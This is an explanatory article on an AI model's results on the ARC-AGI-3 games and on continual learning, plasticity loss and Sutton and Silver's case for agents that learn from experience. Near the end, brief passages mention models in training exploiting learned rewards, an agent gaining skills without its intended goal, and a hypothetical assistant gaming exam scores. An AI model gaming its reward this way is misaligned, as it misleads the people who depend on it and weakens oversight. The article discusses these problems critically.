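A more elaborate harness can greatly improve a given model's score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. With this harness GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent for the same weights in the standard harness. The comparison slightly overstates the harness's effect, because games with low scores got a second run with more reasoning and the better result counted. Even so, July's models already had much of the ability to learn these games, though they had to be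 told how to go about it and Astra did not.

### How Astra plays

Astra writes down what it works out. In one game, where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured bars, it invented a shorthand for its notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" means "lengthen the bar of colour 8 to three units, then shorten the bar of colour 10 to two". Other notes record which cell on the screen operates which control, or where the player stands, which way it faces and what it carries. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and compact.

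In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route planner, then added the rules of combat when it encountered them, and then the movements of patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Astra plans with a learned model, as in model-based reinforcement learning, but without any change to its weights. MuZero's model is an array of numbers that took millions of games to train, whereas Astra's is a page of rules that it can revise after a single unexpected result. The closest earlier program is EMPA, but it started with a list of objects and a language for describing their behaviour. Astra was given only a grid of colours and had to supply both itself.

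With memory and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail or, once they have inferred the mechanics, to use about as many actions as people. It had expected machines to need many more actions than people even once they could win.

The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because the score counts only moves and Astra had unlimited time to think before each one. The testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to save time but not actions. For a person, the quickest way to find out what a key does is often to press it. Astra was also more expensive. Its run of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers cost about $13 per game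 before bonuses.

### The open competition

The foundation's competition limits computing power as well as actions. Entrants must publish their programs, which run without internet access, so commercial models such as Astra cannot take part. In the results released on 4 December 2026, the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The grand prize of $700,000 requires a score of 100 per cent (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, 2026), so it remains unclaimed and carries over to the next contest.

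Tufa Labs had also built StochasticGoose, the convolutional network that won the preview. The team's new entries use a language model instead. ARC Prize (2026) reported after an interim round in June that the team's leading program was a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that played by writing and running Python. It played worse when given tools that the team had made by hand for the games.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, a program that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. It never trains on the games it is playing. One of Frieder's submissions used weights from a further round of reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent's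 own play, but Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

These results are the clearest evidence so far of *fast learning*. Astra worked out games it had not seen, without any change to its weights, and needed fewer actions than most people did. People designed the ARC games one by one to differ from each other and from existing video games, whereas XLand's test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks.

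It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning contributed to Astra's results, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model. Indirect evidence suggests that it contributed a large share. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 models without training in reasoning still did poorly even on the first set of puzzles, however large they were. The games also call for habits such as trying something, checking the result and dropping a failed idea, which became more common in R1-Zero when DeepSeek rewarded correct answers. But Astra probably differs from its predecessors in size, pretraining data and much else, and separating these causes would require comparing the same model with and without its reinforcement learning. That training also started from a model that had already learned from human writing, and nothing in the results suggests that trial and error alone, starting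 from random weights, would have achieved the same performance.

Companies may also have trained their models on games like these. The foundation thinks this happened with its puzzles, on purpose or by accident. A company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones, millions of times. When Google's Gemini 3 was solving puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, it referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC uses, though the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the code. Anyone could invent games in the same way from the 25 public ones, and OpenAI was studying the benchmark closely by July. Models from three rival companies then passed 97 per cent within about ten weeks of one another. They could all have become better at learning, or the companies could have trained them all for the same well-known test.

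Some evidence suggests that the preparation was not narrow. The private games use mechanics that the public ones lack. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended, though the first game in the series was familiar. If Astra did practise on millions of invented games, it would resemble AdA, an agent that learns quickly across the range of tasks it has practised. The fast learning would be real, but we would know less about how far it extends beyond that range.

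The foundation describes the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games always respond the same way to the same action, have a definite end and wait for the player to act, and the foundation says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a successor to ARC-AGI-3 for early 2027 that will require players to come up with new ideas as well as discover existing rules.

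The games are also short, and most take a person a few minutes. Astra's notes last only until the end of each game, and its weights stay the same from one game to the next, so it starts the 55th game without anything it worked out in the previous 54.

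## Learning that does not stop: the case for agents that live by experience

Most neural networks, like Astra, learn only in a training phase, and their weights are fixed before anyone uses them. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers who want to add a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this may cost millions of dollars.

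Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, believe that agents should go on learning from their own actions for as long as they run. Their case is based partly on experiments on what happens to a network that never stops training, and partly on an argument about how machines could come to know more than people.

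### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A network that trains on one task after another can fail in two ways. In *catastrophic forgetting*, new learning overwrites old skills, as it did for the corridor agent. In *loss of plasticity*, the network gets worse at learning anything new. The corridor agent did not have this second problem because it stored what it learned as numbers in a table, which are as easy to change on the thousandth task as on the first.

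Networks are different because of how their units work. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and adds a constant of −0.1. If a large correction moves the constant to −1, the sum can never rise above −0.2, so the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the network's error, so training no longer changes them. The unit is dormant, and a network with many dormant units has few left that can still learn.

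### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta tested how serious this is. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. They trained the network on 1,200 images from each pair and tested it on 200 others before moving on to the next. The tasks do not get harder, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

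In a second test, a network began with five classes of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old classes, which ruled out forgetting as a cause of poor results. The third test used reinforcement learning to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps.

| Test | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
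|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, close to or below a simple linear network by the 2,000th | Kept its ability to learn |
| Adding classes, five at a time | Better than a network trained from scratch at first, 5% worse by the end | No loss |
| Ant on changing floors | Good until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |

The ant also failed when the floor never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. A reinforcement learning agent's training data changes as its behaviour changes, so it faces a form of continual learning even in a fixed environment.

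*Continual backpropagation*, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, is ordinary training with one addition. The program keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w*'s are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3 at that step. A dormant unit contributes nothing, so its score shrinks by 1 per cent per step.

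Every so often, the program resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to 0, so that the unit does not affect the network's output at first. The program then exempts the unit from resets for a fixed number of updates, because a new unit would otherwise have the lowest score and be reset again immediately. Resets are rare. In the second test, the program reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

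The paper concludes that lasting plasticity needs a random ingredient of this kind. Its results are less clear-cut, because a simple penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well for the ant on an unchanging floor, where it made the weights too small for the ant to commit to good behaviour. Dropout, which had helped DQN a little in altered Atari games, worsened the loss of plasticity, so a technique that helps with transfer can harm continual learning.

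These networks were small by current standards. In a further test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would need thousands of training runs.

### Atari games in rotation

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same thing with the Atari games that made DQN famous. They used Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, and had one network play five or ten games in a fixed rotation. Each turn at a game lasted 20 million frames, or nearly four days of play, and they did not reset the network between games. Some experiments ran for 50 days.

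Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each game. In most games it then learned more slowly and reached a lower score each time it returned, until it stopped improving. An agent that erased its memory each time it switched games would have done better, since it would have repeated its first-visit performance on every visit. In Alien, the weights changed only 20 per cent as much on the tenth visit as on the first, although the network's errors had grown. In the last layers, where Rainbow computes its values, fewer than 1 per cent of the units were still active.

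When Abbas and colleagues instead rotated Rainbow through modes of a single game, its performance deteriorated in Breakout but held steady in most modes of Space Invaders. In Freeway, it relearned faster each time it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores, as a continual learner should. Each result comes from only five runs because the experiments took so long, and Abbas and colleagues claim only to show that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

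To fix this, they gave each unit two outputs, one for positive sums and one for negative, so that at least one was almost always active. Rainbow then matched or exceeded its first-visit scores each time it returned to a game in the five-game rotation. But the change did not prevent forgetting, so Rainbow still had to relearn each game on its return.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss also affects agents that learn only from their latest experience, without a replay memory. Several known remedies failed, and some were worse than doing nothing, but a group of methods they call "regenerative" worked consistently, including in Montezuma's Revenge and Procgen. Plasticity loss is harder to diagnose in reinforcement learning than in image tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023)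 points out that when an agent stops improving, it may have lost its plasticity or may just have stopped finding anything new to learn from.

Researchers therefore have several remedies for loss of plasticity that work on small networks. Forgetting is the harder problem. Sutton has called it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The published experiments do not establish this, because the ImageNet test never returned to old tasks and the network in the second test kept training on the old classes. Resetting only the least useful units avoids one way of damaging old skills, but ordinary training can still overwrite the useful units.

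### From the bitter lesson to the era of experience

The broader argument begins with *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019). Over 70 years of AI research, he writes, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Chess researchers who tried to program human understanding lost to deep search, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced hand-made rules. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

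The Go programs fit this pattern well. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessor without training on human games, and knowledge of Go helped KataGo in the short term by making its training about 2.6 times faster. But Sutton chose examples in which the general method won, and he does not say in the essay how long it might take to win in other fields.

Language models are hard to judge by Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" because they use a general learning method and a huge amount of computation, yet most of what they know comes from people. In *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, 钟 (2026) reports that Sutton thinks they do not truly follow the lesson, because they imitate people, cannot really explore and stop learning once in use. But the essay mainly criticizes knowledge that researchers build in by hand, and it counts learning from "huge training sets" as a success. Someone could accept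 the whole essay and still build language models. Rejecting them requires the further claim that there is a limit to what can be learned from human data.

Two years later, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that reward should replace human data as the source of intelligence. The hypothesis is that an agent pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment will need perception, memory, language, social skills and other abilities, and can learn them without a separate objective for each. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. An agent with a reward of 1 for every round pebble might end up studying tides, inventing machinery and founding a company. The main evidence comes from Go, where researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames and struggled to combine them,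 while AlphaZero learned all of them together from wins and losses.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and lacks specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair. If an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its environment was too simple or its algorithm too weak. The paper also gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which was the main difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. CoinRun showed that a correct reward can produce impressive skills without the intended goal.

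In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data puts a ceiling on what a system can learn, because the data that can still improve a strong system is running out and by definition doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. Human judges also impose a limit, because they cannot reward an idea whose value they fail to see. Most commentators, for example, would have rated AlphaGo's move 37 poorly. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits and could correct that only by testing its ideas against the world.

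"Welcome to the Era of Experience" concludes that agents should live in long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and act directly on the world. Their rewards should come from the consequences of their actions. For example, a cooking assistant should learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, not from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Agents should also plan by predicting what their actions will cause.

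There is good evidence that imitation alone limits how well an agent can perform. In Go, a network that learned from its own games overtook one trained on human games within a day. The evidence for doing without human data altogether is much weaker. The paper's own recent examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model, both began with human text.

### Beyond the simulator

Silver and Sutton admit that earlier game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. The weakest part of their argument is the step from Go, which has a perfect simulator and rules that determine the winner, to real-world uses such as a health assistant, which has neither.

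Learning from real-world experience can be slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A health assistant that waited a month to see whether its advice worked would need about 400,000 years to complete as many trials. With a million users it would need only about five months, but those users would be exposed to its early mistakes, and AlphaGo Zero's first games were close to random. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent learn a model of the world and plan with it, much as MuZero does. This reduces the number of real trials needed only where the model is accurate, and the model also has to be learned from experience. They accept that a drug trial cannot finish overnight, and count the delay as a safety benefit because it might slow down AI that improves itself, but it would also slow the learning they hope for.

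The other difficulty is the reward. Some goals are hard to express as a number even in principle. Suppose a security robot visits two doors in turn, and its owner wants it to treat them alike, either locking both or leaving both open. It earns a fixed reward for each choice at each door: *L₁* or *O₁* at the first and *L₂* or *O₂* at the second. The owner wants both matching policies to earn more than both mixed ones, but

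$$(L_1 + L_2) + (O_1 + O_2) = (L_1 + O_2) + (O_1 + L_2)$$

so no choice of rewards can do it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist when the reward depends only on the current situation and action. The robot's problem disappears if the reward can also depend on what it did at the last door, and *Reward is enough* allows for that. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, also separate two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is that a reward can express any goal, and the other is that pursuing a reward produces intelligence. The result about the doors bears on the first.

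*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects on more practical grounds to preferring a single reward number over methods that keep several objectives separate. If a kitchen robot has one number for both cleanliness and breakages, for instance, someone must decide beforehand how many clean plates are worth one broken one.

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable signals, and that a second network could combine them to suit the user. Given the goal "improve my fitness", the network might reward a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was dissatisfied, the network would use their feedback to adjust the mixture. People set goals for one another in a similar way, and change them when someone exploits a loophole.

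This is only a sketch, and DeepSeek avoided learned rewards of this kind because models in training tend to exploit them. Correction by feedback also depends on the user noticing the problem in time. If an assistant raised a student's Spanish exam results by drilling old papers, everyone might be satisfied until the student had to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. They also expect that an agent which keeps learning, unlike a fixed system, could notice people's distress and change its behaviour.

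### Notes instead of new weights

Perhaps agents don't need to change their weights. Astra learned unfamiliar games by writing down rules and revising them, and a language model could in principle keep such notes for years. Silver and Sutton have little reason to object, since they count adaptation through context as learning in a footnote to their paper. The weights also change when companies release new models every few months, though in large steps and not from one user's experience.

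The best reply is the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. *Reward is enough* makes a similar point with the example of a child who might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and so cannot be born with the knowledge for every possible life. On this view, an agent must keep learning after release, however much it was trained beforehand.

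That shows agents need to keep learning, but not that they need to do it by updating their weights. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules but may work less well for skills, since people don't learn to play the piano just by reading advice. Memory outside the weights also has a limited size, and AdA adapted for longer when its memory was larger. A direct test would give two agents the same long series of related games, let one keep notes and the other update its weights, and compare how quickly each learned the last game.

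### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run a new company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune (2026) says he is often considered one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, for arguing that no other method could take AI beyond human knowledge. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Nvidia, Google and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund took part (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). The company had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). By September it had hired Junhyuk Oh, who had led the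 work on machine-discovered learning rules, to run reinforcement learning.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, gives the clearest account of the company's plan. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that starts without pretraining or any human data and discovers everything for itself, from basic movement to new science. This goes further than the 2025 paper, whose examples started from human data.

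Huang and Lin support the plan by saying that removing human data raised AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000, but most of that gain had other causes. AlphaGo Master had the same network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Judging by their match, it was only about 360 points weaker than the larger version of Zero. Even some of those points may be due to Master's hand-designed features or Zero's longer training.

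The superlearner is meant to learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulator, the agent would gain experience quickly and safely, but people would have to decide what the simulator contains and what it rewards. The agent could rediscover physics there only if the builders had included enough of it.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game developer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. They consider synthetic data "a big mistake", and their big world hypothesis implies that no simulator can replace the real world. Silver and Sutton, who wrote about the era of experience together, therefore seem to disagree about where the experience should come from.

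The lab takes its name from OaK (Options and Knowledge), Sutton's design for an agent that learns for as long as it runs. An *option* is a course of action that lasts many steps, like the skills that Wayfarer discovered in Atari games. The agent would learn what each option leads to and use those predictions to plan far ahead without considering every small movement.

Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns continually on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The closest published result is continual backpropagation, and its test with 100 classes used a network tens of thousands of times smaller.
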